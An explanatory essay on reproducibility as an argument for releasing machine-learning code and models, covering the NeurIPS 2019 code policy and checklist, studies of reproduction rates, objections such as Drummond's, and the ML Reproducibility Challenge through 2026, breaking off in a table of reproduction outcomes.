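# Scientific reproducibility as a reason for releasing AI code and models

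## What reproducibility means and why it became a reason to release code

A scientific result is reproducible if other people can obtain it again by following the same steps. In machine learning, where AI programs learn from examples, researchers have argued since the 2000s that authors are obliged to publish their code with their papers so that others can reproduce the results. The most prominent advocate has been Joelle Pineau, a computer scientist at McGill University who also led the Fundamental AI Research team at Facebook (now Meta) until 2025, according to her McGill webpage. Developers have since given similar reasons for letting anyone download their trained AI models, but critics dispute whether this reasoning applies to models.

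### Four words and one classifier

Suppose a team builds a classifier, a program that sorts photographs of leaves into healthy and diseased, and reports in a paper that it labels 90% of test photographs correctly. The team's training data was several thousand leaf photographs that a botanist had already labelled. The classifier is a very long formula full of adjustable numbers, called weights, which start out random, so its first answers are guesses. The team's code feeds in photographs, measures how wrong the answers are, adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this thousands of times. Whatever the classifier learns is stored in the weights, so someone with a copy of them and a short program to run the formula can sort leaves without seeing the training photographs.

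Training also depends on hyperparameters and a random seed. Hyperparameters are settings that people choose before training, such as the size of each nudge or the number of weights. The random seed is the number that starts the computer's random-number generator, so it determines the initial weights and the order of the photographs. Training with another seed produces a slightly different classifier, which might score 88% or 91%.

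Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*, adopted a terminology that depends on whether the checker keeps or changes the data and the analysis. Applied to the leaves, it looks like this:

| | Same code | New code or analysis |
|---|---|---|
| **Same photographs** | Reproducible: rerun the team's program and get 90% again | Robust: write a fresh program from the paper's description and still get about 90% |
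| **New photographs** | Replicable: run the team's program on newly collected leaves and get about 90% | Generalisable: change both and reach the same conclusion |

Other researchers use these words differently, sometimes with the first two swapped, so figures from different studies should be compared with care. How close "about" has to be depends partly on the size of the test set. If the test set holds 1,000 photographs, the standard error of a 90% score is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000), or roughly one percentage point, so a checker who gets 89% on new leaves has not contradicted the original result.

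A reproducible result can still be wrong. If some test photographs slipped into the training data, the team's code will return the same inflated 90% every time anyone runs it. Testing on new leaves, or with a program someone else wrote, would be more likely to expose the mistake.

### From seismic images to machine learning

Calls to release research code predate those in machine learning. Jon Claerbout, a geophysicist at Stanford, worked on turning seismic recordings into pictures of the Earth's interior, a field where, by his account, hardly anyone redid an earlier PhD thesis. In *Electronic Documents Give Reproducible Research a New Meaning*, Claerbout and Karrenbach (1992) described publications on CD-ROM in which a button in a figure's caption recalculated the figure from its data, parameters and programs. They wrote that checking no longer took an expert because "a clerk can do it"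 by deleting the figures, running the command to rebuild them, and seeing whether they come back. They labelled each figure reproducible or nonreproducible, and in a progress report with 246 illustrations, somewhat more than half were labelled reproducible.

Buckheit and Donoho (1995), in *WaveLab and Reproducible Research*, turned this practice into a principle. The two Stanford statisticians published the code behind every figure in their articles on wavelets, a technique for analysing signals. Paraphrasing Claerbout, they wrote that an article about computational science "is merely advertising of the scholarship", and that the scholarship itself is the software and the instructions that generated the figures. They compared a figure without its software to a theorem without its proof. Their evidence was a set of embarrassing stories, mostly their own. In one, which they say combines two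 incidents, an author can't tell a reader which parameters generated a published picture because he has forgotten them. In another, a student keeps telling a professor that an idea doesn't work, and neither can tell whether the problem is the idea, the program, the parameters or the way the student plots the result.

When someone tries to reproduce a result from the paper alone and fails, the claim may be false, the paper may leave out a step, or the person may have made a mistake. With the original code, they can start to tell which of these happened.

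Sonnenburg, Braun and colleagues (2007) extended the argument to machine learning in *The Need for Open Source Software in Machine Learning*. Yann LeCun, later the founding director of Facebook's AI lab, was one of the paper's sixteen authors. They pointed out that theory can seldom predict how well a learning algorithm will do on real data, so researchers have to compare methods by experiment. Yet reviewers accepted papers with too little detail for anyone to repeat the work. They cited an exchange in the same journal in which one group could not reproduce another's results and the other group blamed the operating system. They also wrote that researchers may "help their new algorithms along" by restarting a run with a new seed when something goes wrong, and that full disclosure would expose this. They conceded that hard evidence comparing open and proprietary software was difficult to get,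 and argued "from moral, ethical and social grounds".

### Measuring the problem in reinforcement learning

Ten years later, a group that included Pineau published measurements for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) covers four algorithms, TRPO, PPO, DDPG and ACKTR, that new papers routinely used as baselines, the established methods a new one has to beat. The group trained them on simulated bodies that learn to move, chiefly HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, and Hopper, a single leg. They changed one factor at a time and ran each setting five times with different seeds.

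Network size alone could decide success or failure. On HalfCheetah, PPO averaged a return (total reward) of 2,201 when its policy network, the part that picks actions, had two layers of 64 units, and −1,180 when the layers had 400 and 300. "Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters" notes that the larger network may have needed other settings adjusted to match, but readers can't check this when a paper omits those settings. Multiplying the rewards by a constant, a common trick with DDPG, sometimes stopped it from learning at all. The choice of task mattered as much. Of the four algorithms, DDPG came first on HalfCheetah and last on Hopper, while TRPO came last on HalfCheetah and first on Hopper, so an author could make either one look best by choosing the task.

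The group ran TRPO on HalfCheetah ten times, changing only the random seed, then split the runs into two sets of five and averaged each set. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms. A t-test, the standard check on whether two averages differ by more than chance, gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016. That would normally be strong evidence of a real difference, but the algorithm and settings were the same in both sets. The exact p-value is not very reliable, because it came from a single split and the test averaged over the whole course of training. The result is still a warning, because published comparisons often used five runs or fewer, and some authors reported only their best few runs.

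The group also compared different programs that implement the same algorithm. With the same 64-by-64 policy network, the average returns, with standard errors over five runs, were:

| Algorithm | Implementation | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | Original authors' code | 1,939 ± 140 | 2,674 ± 227 |
| TRPO | rllab | 834 ± 317 | 1,303 ± 89 |
| TRPO | OpenAI Baselines | 205 ± 256 | 2,828 ± 70 |
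| DDPG | OpenAI Baselines | 4,198 ± 606 | 1,632 ± 459 |
| DDPG | rllab++ | 2,771 ± 535 | 593 ± 155 |
| DDPG | rllab | 1,573 ± 385 | 749 ± 271 |

On HalfCheetah, one implementation of TRPO scored more than nine times as high as another. Part of the gap comes from known differences in design. For instance, the rllab version estimates future reward with a linear function, while the others use a neural network. Authors leave out these details when they write "we compared against TRPO".

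These findings support different remedies. The gap between implementations is a direct argument for publishing code, since an algorithm's name doesn't specify which code researchers ran. The seed result is an argument for more runs and proper statistics. Publishing code would not fix that problem by itself, because anyone who reruns a lucky seed gets the same lucky score. Still, Henderson and colleagues could show either effect only because other groups had published their implementations.

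Pineau became interested in reproducibility through her students. In Meta AI's *How the AI community can get serious about reproducibility*, she recalls that when they tried to improve another lab's reinforcement-learning model, they found, after much digging and correspondence, that they needed some "creative manipulations" to get near the published results. She also saw it as unfair that groups with more computing power can do more runs and report the best ones, a point she made in a *Nature* interview that the petroleum industry magazine JPT excerpted as *This AI Researcher Is Trying To Ward Off a Reproducibility Crisis*.

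Pineau made the case for reproducibility to the whole field in a lecture at NeurIPS, the largest machine-learning conference, in December 2018. *Reproducible, Reusable, and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Pineau, 2018) surveyed 50 reinforcement-learning papers that had appeared that year at three leading conferences. All of them contained experiments, and 55% linked to code. Ninety per cent gave every hyperparameter for the paper's own algorithm, but only 60% did so for the baselines. This gap is worrying because a badly tuned baseline can make a new method look better than it is. Only 20% explained how the hyperparameters were chosen, and 5% applied a significance test. The sample is small and the percentages must be rounded (5% of 50 is 2.5 papers), but the share that tested for significance is very low under any plausible rounding. In the lecture, Pineau also proposed the checklist that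 NeurIPS adopted the following year.

### The argument, premise by premise

The people who make this case seldom write it out in full. Put as an argument, it goes:

1. A result deserves belief only if people other than its authors can check it.
2. To check a computational result, other people need the code and data behind it.
3. Authors who ask for belief owe their readers the means of checking.
4. Therefore authors of computational results should release their code and data.

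Almost no one in the field disputes that results should be checkable. In her lecture, Pineau quoted a report to the US National Science Foundation that calls reproducibility a "minimum necessary condition" for a finding to be believable. Reproducing a result is not enough to show that it is correct, because a rerun repeats any mistakes in the original.

The best direct evidence on whether checkers need the code came late, in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues, 2024). The researchers took 30 highly cited AI papers from 2012, 2014 and 2016, set aside eight whose data or hardware they could not get, and spent up to 40 hours on each of the rest without contacting the authors. They fully or partly reproduced 86% of the papers that shared code and data (six of seven) and 33% of those that shared only data (five of fifteen). Messy or badly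 documented code did not appear to make reproduction less likely. The sample is small, and authors who share code may be more careful. The time limit also put papers without code at a disadvantage, though checkers have limited time in practice too.

So the second premise is too strong. A third of the papers without code held up, and in an earlier study Edward Raff reimplemented 63.5% of 255 machine-learning papers from their descriptions. In the terminology above, Raff was testing robustness. Pineau and colleagues report that his success rate was 85% when the original authors helped and 4% when they did not reply, and they caution that authors who trusted their results may have been readier to help. A weaker premise still holds: without the code, checking a paper takes much more work, and a failed attempt is much weaker evidence against it. That is enough for a strong presumption in favour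 of release, though it doesn't make every paper without code unscientific.

The early advocates were most cautious about imposing a duty on authors. Buckheit and Donoho thought that "one can never require researchers to publish their code" and hoped that those who shared would do better science. Some reasons for withholding are good, such as patient confidentiality. If privacy can override an obligation to share, other concerns presumably can too.

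### Checking a claim and reusing the work

Almost every advocate of releasing code for reproducibility has also argued that it helps others reuse the work. Claerbout and Karrenbach wanted readers to verify results and adapt them to new circumstances. Sonnenburg and colleagues put reproducibility first in their list of eleven advantages, but most of the others concern reuse, such as quicker adoption by industry, less repeated programming, and an easier start for newcomers. Facebook's Papers with Code team gave both reasons when it introduced a code checklist in 2020, according to Meta AI's *New code completeness checklist and reproducibility updates*.

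Ordinary research code didn't need separate arrangements for checking and reuse, because uploading the files allowed both. Checking the leaf classifier requires a competent person with enough access to test the 90% figure, for as long as the test lasts. That person doesn't need the right to build a product on it. Reuse requires a copy to keep, a licence to change it, and preferably many people who have both. Claerbout's group had already separated checking from reuse by accident. Besides shipping CD-ROMs, it let readers in Colorado and Hawaii open a document over the network and press its buttons while the software ran at Stanford, so they could recalculate a figure without having a copy of the program.

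### From code to weights

The team claims that training a classifier this way on these photographs will make it right nine times in ten. A sceptic with the code, photographs, hyperparameters and seed can repeat the training and get their own weights, so nothing so far obliges the team to release its weights. To conclude that authors must also release the trained model, one has to assume that outsiders cannot adequately check the claim without the weights.

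Retraining a model is not always a workable way to check a claim about it. Retraining may cost more than any checker can pay. Pineau and colleagues acknowledged this objection to code release, naming the Go program AlphaGo and the language model BERT as too demanding for most researchers to rerun, but replied that other groups had reproduced both within months. That reply gets weaker as training gets more expensive. The claim may also be about one particular model, for example that it refuses dangerous requests, and a copy retrained with a different seed would be a different model.

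Outsiders can sometimes check a result without a copy of the model. The sceptic could send new leaf photographs to the team's server and count the correct answers. This is called structured access when developers set the conditions under which outsiders study a model they do not hold. The sceptic then has to trust that the server runs the model in the paper, and cannot examine its internals to see why it makes mistakes. A copy of the weights would let the sceptic repeat the test but not the training, so test photographs that leaked into the training data could go unnoticed. To check for such leaks, outsiders also need the training data, which many developers of downloadable models keep private.

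Releasing weights also shifts the balance from checking toward reuse. Someone who downloads training code still has to find the data and pay for the computing. Someone who downloads weights has a working model immediately and can modify it at will, whatever reason the developer gave for the release. Nobody minds this when the model identifies leaves. When a model could help someone write malware, anyone arguing for release has to weigh the value of the extra checking against the marginal risk, which is the harm the download adds beyond what existing models and tools already allow.

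## The NeurIPS 2019 reproducibility programme

NeurIPS took up Pineau's proposals for its 2019 conference and made her its first Reproducibility Chair. The programme consisted of a policy on releasing code, a checklist that all authors had to fill in, and a challenge in which volunteers tried to reproduce accepted papers. The conference received 6,743 submissions that year, so the programme was a large trial of whether a conference can get researchers to make their work checkable without forcing them. Most of the evidence on its results comes from Pineau and colleagues, including all four of the conference's programme chairs, so the people who evaluated the programme had also run it. They are frank about how little they could prove.

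### The code policy

In NeurIPS's *Call For Papers* (2019), the organisers said they expected, but did not require, code with accepted papers. The policy applied only to papers that proposed a new or modified algorithm and tested it in experiments, so it exempted pure theory and comparisons of existing methods. Authors submitted their papers in May but had until 27 October 2019, the deadline for final versions, to supply code. Reviewers therefore judged most papers without code, and the policy did not cover rejected papers.

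Two clauses made compliance even easier. Authors could submit code that would not run as submitted because it needed a confidential dataset, unusual hardware or commercial software, as long as they explained what was missing. They could also submit a new implementation instead of the code that produced the paper's results.

Allowing a fresh implementation weakened the check. Suppose the leaf team published a rewritten program and a reader got 86% from it instead of 90%. The reader couldn't tell whether the original program had a bug, the rewrite had one, or the team had reported a lucky seed. Henderson and colleagues had already shown that two implementations of the same algorithm can give very different results. Still, the clause probably brought in code from companies that could not publish their internal software, and a working official version is much better than no code.

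### The checklist

The organisers tested an early version of the checklist with NeurIPS 2018 authors, who filled it in when they submitted their final papers in January 2019. The 2019 authors used version 1.2, dated 27 March 2019. They had to complete it when they submitted in May, and again in October if their paper was accepted. For each item they chose "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and could add a comment. Reviewers saw the answers.

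The checklist has 17 items. In the table, the right-hand column applies each one to the leaf classifier.

| The paper includes | For the leaf classifier |
|---|---|
| **Models and algorithms** | |
| A clear description of the mathematics, algorithm or model | The formula and the training procedure |
| An analysis of complexity (time, memory, sample size) | How training time grows with the number of photographs |
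| A link to source code, listing all dependencies | The training program and the software libraries it needs |
| **Theoretical claims** | |
| A statement of the result | Not applicable |
| An explanation of any assumptions | Not applicable |
| A complete proof | Not applicable |
| **Figures and tables of results** | |
| How the authors collected the data, with the sample size | Who photographed and labelled the leaves, and how many |
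| A link to the dataset or simulation | The photographs |
| Any data left out, and any pre-processing | Blurred pictures discarded, the rest cropped |
| How the authors split the data | Which photographs served for training, tuning and testing |
| The hyperparameters: range tried, method of choice, final values | Which network sizes the team tried and why it kept one |
| The exact number of evaluation runs | How many seeds |
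| How the authors ran the experiments | The order of steps and the commands |
| A definition of the measure reported | The share of test photographs sorted correctly |
| Clearly defined error bars | Whether "±1" is a standard deviation or a standard error |
| An average and a measure of spread | The mean and variation across seeds |
| The computing hardware | Which chips |

All of these items concern disclosure. An author who ran a single seed can truthfully tick "the exact number of evaluation runs", because the checklist sets no minimum. That suited a field whose papers range from proofs to robot experiments, but it means a weak study can satisfy every item. Only two items call for artefacts that outsiders could use, the code and the dataset, and none mentions a trained model.

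### What authors and reviewers did

Code became much more common, as the figures that Pineau and colleagues give for three successive conferences show (ICML is the second-largest machine-learning conference):

| Conference | Submissions | Code at submission | Code at final version | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2018 | 4,856 | no figure | under 50% | Authors may attach code |
| ICML 2019 | 3,424 | 36% | 67% | Organisers "highly encourage" code and will take it into account |
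| NeurIPS 2019 | 6,743 | 40% | 74.4% | Organisers expect code with new algorithms but do not require it |

The figures at submission cover all papers and those at the final version cover only accepted ones, so the rise from 40% to 74.4% reflects both authors adding code later and, possibly, reviewers favouring papers that already had it. ICML's numbers may also be slightly too high, because its chairs counted detailed pseudocode, an outline of a program in semi-formal language, as code. Their rules appeared on the machine-learning blog hunch.net, which also published a 2019 post titled *Code submission should be encouraged but not compulsory*.

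Pineau and colleagues sorted papers by the affiliation of the first and last author. Academic authors were more willing to release code overall. Industry authors tended to leave it out in May, but by October most reported having supplied it. Reviewers still accepted a larger share of papers from industry than from academia, so withholding code until acceptance did not obviously hurt anyone. The October deadline seems to have suited companies, perhaps because internal approval takes time.

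Authors themselves reported the 40% figure for code at submission. At least one reviewer confirmed the code for 71.5% of those papers. If every unconfirmed claim were false, the true share would be about 28%, which is a lower bound because some reviewers will have overlooked an attachment.

The organisers also surveyed reviewers about the code and were pleasantly surprised by the answers. Reviewers reported in 5,298 reviews that the paper came with code. They had looked at the code in 2,255 of these reviews (43%), and it had helped with the review in 1,315 (25%). In another 3,881 reviews, the paper had no code and the reviewer wished it had. The organisers did not ask whether reviewers had run the code.

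When asked whether the checklist was useful for evaluating the paper, 34% of reviewers said yes. Among authors, 97% said they had clearly described their model and 87% said they had defined the measures they reported, but 36% said that error bars did not apply to their paper. Only 9% of submissions listed theory as their main subject, so many of the papers in that 36% must have been experimental.

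### Why the numbers don't show better papers

Papers submitted with code got higher scores from reviewers (p < 10⁻⁸). For many checklist items, papers that answered yes had higher acceptance rates. Reviewers who found the checklist useful also gave papers higher scores. These correlations alone don't show that the programme improved the research.

Careful teams probably run more seeds, write more clearly, finish early enough to tidy up their code, and fill in forms properly. Their papers would score well even if nobody had asked for code. A very small p-value makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it can't separate the effect of the code from the effect of the team's carefulness. For the usefulness question, cause may run the other way, since a reviewer who likes a paper may rate its checklist more favourably.

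It is similarly unclear how much of the rise from under 50% to 74.4% the policy caused. ICML reached 67% in the same year with a different rule, which suggests that habits were changing across the field. The policy may have sped this up, but the data contain no comparison group of NeurIPS authors who were not subject to it.

Pineau and colleagues acknowledge all this in general terms, writing that "we do not have concluding evidence" of an effect on the quality of papers. They are encouraged that submissions grew by nearly 40% in 2019, because the new requirements evidently did not drive authors away. This seems right, if modest. *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist*, by the 2021 programme chairs Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021), gives the usual growth as roughly 40% a year, so 2019 was on trend.

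NeurIPS could have run a proper experiment, for instance by showing checklist answers to a random half of reviewers. It did something comparable in 2014, when two separate groups of reviewers judged the same tenth of the submissions. With an acceptance rate of 22.5%, each group rejected about 57% of the papers the other accepted. This is a further reason for caution about the 2019 results, because it suggests that acceptance is a very noisy measure of a paper's quality.

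### Checklists in language research

Conferences on natural language processing (NLP), which deals with text and speech, copied the idea of a checklist in 2020, and their records show more fully how authors answer. Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, analysed 10,405 anonymous checklists from four of these conferences in 2020 and 2021. As at NeurIPS, authors had to fill in the form but could answer no to any question.

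Authors reported linking to code for only 46% of papers. Reviewers rated these papers 0.30 points higher for reproducibility on a five-point scale than papers without code, the largest difference for any checklist item. Yet they accepted papers with and without code at nearly the same rate. If that holds generally, releasing code does little to improve a paper's chances of acceptance. Papers without code often left out other details too. About a fifth of them reported none of the efficiency measures on the checklist, such as running time or model size, which are hard to work out without the code.

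Papers with more yes answers were more likely to be accepted, except that those with yes for every item fell below the trend at all four conferences. Magnusson and colleagues suspect that some authors answered yes throughout without considering each item, because the form was compulsory and they could not leave it blank. The dip is also mildly encouraging, because it suggests that reviewers judged the papers rather than the checklist answers.

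To test whether the checklist changed what authors reported, Magnusson and colleagues compared their data with a hand check of 50 papers from a 2018 conference. They found higher rates in their own data for eight of ten items. Their figures, unlike the 2018 ones, are authors' own claims, so some of the gain is probably exaggeration. Applying the 71.5% confirmation rate from NeurIPS would cut the share of papers with code from 46% to about 33%. The answers hardly changed across the four conferences, so any improvement from the checklist seems to have come at the start.

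They recommended making the answers public so that authors would take more care. EMNLP, one of the same conferences, published the forms for all its accepted papers in 2025. By then the checklist had expanded to cover ethics and social impact. For *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, Jinnath and Zhao (2026) collected 3,214 of these forms, extracted the answers with an AI model and checked a sample by hand. Authors who answered no were supposed to explain why. In the main conference track, about 45% of the 2,074 explanations were missing or had ten words or fewer. In 6% of all checklists, an answer to a main question contradicted the answers beneath it. Word count is a crude test, since "the data belong to a hospital" is a decent explanation in six words, but the contradictions are harder to excuse. Publication may still have helped a little, but no one can measure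 by how much, because earlier answers stayed private and the questions have changed. Authors answered yes more often to questions about reproducibility than to those about risks or human participants.

### Four objections

Pineau and colleagues list the objections they heard most often to having any code policy at all.

Some research, for example in medicine and finance, uses data that must stay confidential. "Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research", the report on the programme, suggests that researchers in this position add results on a public benchmark, a standard dataset that anyone can download. Outsiders can then check whether the method works on the benchmark, but they still can't check the results on the confidential data, which may be the main reason to read the paper.

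Companies may also own the software, or have built on libraries they can't share. But many industry authors did supply code, and their papers did well, so the policy did not shut companies out. This is weaker evidence that they released what someone would need to check their results, because the policy let them leave out proprietary components and rewrite the rest.

The third objection is the cost of computing, to which Pineau and colleagues replied that other groups had soon rebuilt AlphaGo and BERT. For AlphaGo they cite the paper on ELF OpenGo, which came from Facebook, so the example shows that a very large company could check another one's work. The hunch.net post, *Code submission should be encouraged but not compulsory*, draws a different conclusion from a similar case. It treats reproducibility as "a value but not an absolute value" and argues that the field gained from the publication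 of AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo, even if no one could repeat the result. A conference that insisted on full reproducibility would have had to reject the paper. This is a good argument against compulsion, and it fits the way NeurIPS wrote its policy. But game-playing is an unusually easy case. Unlike a two-point gain on a benchmark, AlphaGo's strength could be seen in public matches against the best human players, without anyone reading its code.

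The last objection is that shared code spreads mistakes, since rerunning it repeats any bugs. Pineau and colleagues agree that writing a new program from the paper's description is valuable, but reply that code, like a mathematical proof, is much easier to check than to produce from scratch. They point to how long Fermat's Last Theorem went without a proof. The comparison holds only for people who read the code, because rerunning a program does little to check it.

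### Drummond's case against rerunning

Chris Drummond, a researcher at the National Research Council of Canada, had pushed this last objection much further in *Replicability is not Reproducibility* (2009). He was answering Sonnenburg and colleagues, who wanted authors to share their full code so that others could reproduce experiments exactly. Drummond uses "replicability" for rerunning the same code on the same data, which the NeurIPS report calls "reproducibility". He uses "reproducibility" for getting the same result from a different experiment.

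His main example is the speed of light. In the 1670s the Danish astronomer Ole Rømer noticed that the timing of eclipses of Io, a moon of Jupiter, depended on where the Earth was in its orbit. He concluded that light takes time to cross the distance. Many astronomers instead attributed the variation to Jupiter's orbit and the way its moons affect one another. James Bradley's work on small shifts in the apparent positions of stars, which had nothing to do with Jupiter, convinced most of them more than fifty years later. Repeating Rømer's observations with the same telescope would not have settled the question, since both explanations predicted the same eclipse times.

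Drummond concludes that a second experiment adds more support the more it differs from the first. An exact rerun is the weakest test possible and can show only that the authors did what they said they did. He saw this as a check for fraud, which he thought too rare to justify the work, and he worried that policing would breed distrust. In an online debate that year, a colleague asked for an example from machine learning, and Drummond chose the idea that unlabelled examples can improve a classifier. He wrote that rerunning the first experiment would add nothing to the case for that idea, while trying other algorithms and datasets would add a great deal.

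He is right about ideas of that sort. But many machine-learning papers make a narrower claim, such as that a new method scored 90% on a test where the older one scored 87%. It helps to know whether the 90% is real before varying the experiment, and honest mistakes are a much more common reason for doubt than fraud. Sonnenburg replied in the same debate that he often struggled just to get the published result again.

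Sharing code also makes it easier to run the varied experiments that Drummond wanted. Henderson and colleagues, for example, relied on other groups' published programs for their comparisons. On the other hand, people are less likely to write their own program when they can use a published one, so a whole field can end up relying on a single implementation and its bugs. Drummond's argument therefore does little to weaken the case for releasing code, but it is a reason not to treat a successful rerun as confirmation. The same would apply to a downloaded model that returns the score its developer reported.

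### Papers with Code and the arrival of trained models

The checklist first included trained models in April 2020. Version 2.0 of McGill University's *The Machine Learning Reproducibility Checklist* (2020) added a section on shared code with five items: the program's software dependencies, the training code, the evaluation code, the trained model or models, and a table of results with the exact command that produces them. According to a note, the paper and the code are separate artefacts and each needs its own checklist.

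The five items match those on a list that Papers with Code published at the same time. Robert Stojnic and Ross Taylor started Papers with Code in 2018 as a free website that linked papers to their code and kept leaderboards of the best published scores on each benchmark. Facebook acquired it in December 2019. The founders said they joined "to further accelerate our growth", according to the trade publication DevClass. In April 2020, Meta AI announced that the new code completeness checklist would be part of the submission process for NeurIPS 2020. Facebook therefore employed both the person who wrote the paper checklist and the team behind the code checklist.

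Asking for the trained model makes sense for reproducibility, because with the leaf team's weights and evaluation code, a reader can recompute the 90% in minutes without retraining anything. Papers with Code also wanted the list to help with reuse, and the evidence in its guide to releasing research code was mainly about reuse. It found that, among code released with NeurIPS 2019 papers, projects with more of the five items tended to have more stars on GitHub, the site where most researchers host their code. Stars are a rough measure of popularity and don't show that anyone checked the result. The pattern may also arise because well-known labs both document their code better and attract more attention.

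By 2020 a conference was using its reproducibility checklist to invite authors to share model weights, and no one seems to have treated this as a separate decision from sharing code. The request was small at the time because it applied only to authors who had chosen to share code, they could answer no, and most of the models were research prototypes with little potential for misuse.

Meta closed Papers with Code in July 2025, on the 24th or 25th according to Codesota's *Papers with Code shut down in July 2025* and on the 24th according to Coursera. Coursera adds that Julien Chaumond, chief technology officer of the model-hosting company Hugging Face, announced a partnership with Meta the next day to replace the site. Its address now leads to a Hugging Face page of trending papers. The code survived because it was hosted on GitHub and similar sites, but Codesota's *Papers with Code, retired*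 (2026) reports that the leaderboards were lost. Codesota runs a rival service and so has an interest in stressing the loss, but the leaderboards did let readers see who held the top score on a benchmark and go straight to the code behind it.

In June 2026 Niels Rogge, a member of Hugging Face's open-source team, wrote that he had been working on a revival. AI agents read papers in bulk and build the leaderboards, and he checks the results himself for now. One person can presumably confirm that a score matches the paper it came from, but rerunning thousands of experiments to see whether the scores are right would be much harder.

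### What NeurIPS asks for in 2026

The code policy for the 2020 conference still expected code without requiring it, and added advice on storing new datasets where they would remain available (NeurIPS, 2020). A year later the organisers merged the reproducibility checklist into a longer one that also covers ethics and possible harms. Beygelzimer and colleagues explained that answering yes to a question is generally preferable, but that answering no is sometimes fine and is not a reason to reject a paper. They wanted authors to think about the questions while writing, so they put the checklist into the document template.

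The checklist now has 16 questions and stricter procedural rules. The template from NeurIPS (2026) requires authors to justify every answer, including "not applicable", in a sentence or two. Organisers can reject a paper without review if the checklist is missing, and the answers appear with the published paper. The guidance still recommends Papers with Code for looking up dataset licences, although Meta closed the site a year earlier.

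Code remains optional. In its code guidelines, NeurIPS "strongly encouraged" authors to submit it, and reviewers can't reject a paper for lacking it unless the code is central to the contribution, as with a new open-source benchmark. The NeurIPS (2026) main-track handbook lets authors leave out commercial libraries and asks them to explain why, much as in 2019.

NeurIPS requires every submission to offer "some reasonable avenue for reproducibility", such as code and data, detailed instructions, a checkpoint, or access to a model that the developer hosts. A paper that introduces a large language model must give readers a way to use the model or rebuild it. Developers of closed models may restrict access, for example to registered users, but other researchers should have "some path to reproducing or verifying the results".

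Like the advocates' argument for releasing code, this position requires that others be able to check a claim, but it does not assume that they need the artefacts to do so. A company can therefore publish a paper on a model without releasing its weights, provided that outsiders can test the model.

The 2026 checklist also has a question that was not in the 2019 version. Authors who release models with a high risk of misuse, such as language models and image generators, should describe their safeguards, for instance usage rules that people must accept before getting access. The checklist thus includes a downloadable checkpoint as one way to make a paper reproducible, but also prompts authors to consider controlling who can have it.

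## The ML Reproducibility Challenge, from course project to conference track

The third part of the NeurIPS 2019 programme was the reproducibility challenge, in which volunteers tried to reproduce accepted papers. Pineau had started it in 2018 at ICLR, another leading machine-learning conference, and most of the first participants were graduate students who did it as their final course project. ICLR suited them because it posts submissions on a public website, OpenReview, during review, so students could pick a paper and question its authors on the site's message board. Pineau and colleagues report that participants from 31 institutions claimed 123 papers in that first round.

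### From claiming a paper to publishing a report

NeurIPS opened its 2019 challenge on 31 October, four days after the deadline for authors to supply code. Participants claimed an accepted paper and tested its experimental results, using the authors' code where it existed or writing their own. They could ask the authors for help through OpenReview, and then submitted a report, often with a link to their own code. Reviewers from the conference read the reports and chose a few for ReScience, an open journal of reproductions. All the submitted reports stayed public on OpenReview.

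| Edition | Papers open to checking | Turnout |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2018 | 981 submissions | 123 papers claimed |
| ICLR 2019 | 1,591 submissions | 90 papers claimed, 26 reports reviewed |
| NeurIPS 2019 | about 1,420 accepted papers | 173 papers claimed, 84 reports reviewed |
| NeurIPS 2026 | papers from top conferences and journals since 2025 | 16 reports accepted |

The 2019 participants came from 63 universities and 10 company labs and claimed about 12% of the papers NeurIPS had accepted. Reviewers assessed about half as many reports as there were claimed papers, and Pineau and colleagues don't explain the difference. Some students who made no progress probably gave up without writing a report. If so, the reports make papers look easier to reproduce than they are.

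The organisers widened the challenge to seven conferences in 2020 and nine in 2022. A bigger problem was that researchers had little reason to take part once the course was over. A reproduction proposes no new method and sets no record, so reviewers who look for novelty seldom reward it. *Position* (2025), an essay calling for conferences to create a track for refutations and critiques, describes how this neglect lets flawed papers win prizes and leads other researchers to waste time building on them. One of its examples is a privacy paper that won an award at ICML 2022 and that other researchers later contested.

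The organisers have tried to make reproductions count for more on a CV, in steps described in their announcement of the latest edition, NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026*. In 2023 they moved from ReScience to *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a better-known journal with open reviewing. The eighth edition took place at Princeton University in August 2025, and Sinha's (2024) *ML Reproducibility Challenge 2025* advertised it as the first to meet in person. For 2026 the challenge became an official track of NeurIPS.

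NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* requires that TMLR accept a study first, after which a committee checks only that it fits the track. The track welcomes confirmations, partial replications and failures. The call strongly recommends sharing code but does not require it, so someone could in principle present a failed reproduction at NeurIPS that nobody else can rerun.

The website of the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge (2026) lists 16 accepted papers, which their authors will present in Sydney on 10 December. Two teams examined the same paper on interpreting a type of neural network, and two others, which shared an author, examined FACTER, a fairness method. A journal article takes far more work than a course report, so the track now produces a few thorough studies, whereas the 2019 challenge produced dozens of quicker ones. The papers it covers are checked more carefully,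 but most of the literature goes unchecked.

### Why the organisers give no score

Pineau and colleagues noticed that some readers wanted a "reproducibility score" for each paper, but decided that most findings were too detailed to reduce to a single score. The 2026 organisers likewise wrote, "Reproducibility is not a binary outcome".

The study by Gundersen and colleagues shows the difficulty well, because they recorded what happened to every experiment in each paper. They defined an experiment as one method run on one dataset. If their own run gave the same numbers as the paper, they called it identical. If the numbers differed but supported the same conclusion, they called it consistent. Anything else was a failure. A paper was a success if all the experiments they finished were identical or consistent, and a partial success if the results were mixed. Four of their 22 papers, all from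 2012, came out like this:

| Paper | What the authors shared | Experiments in the paper | Finished | Agreed | Failed | Verdict by the definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saad, Bovik and Charrier | Code and data | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Success |
| Li, Niu and Xiao | Data | 46 | 46 | 34 | 12 | Partial success |
| Akay and Karaboga | Data | 68 | 8 | 1 | 7 | Partial success |
| Peng and colleagues | Code and data | 31 | 24 | 0 | 24 | Failure |

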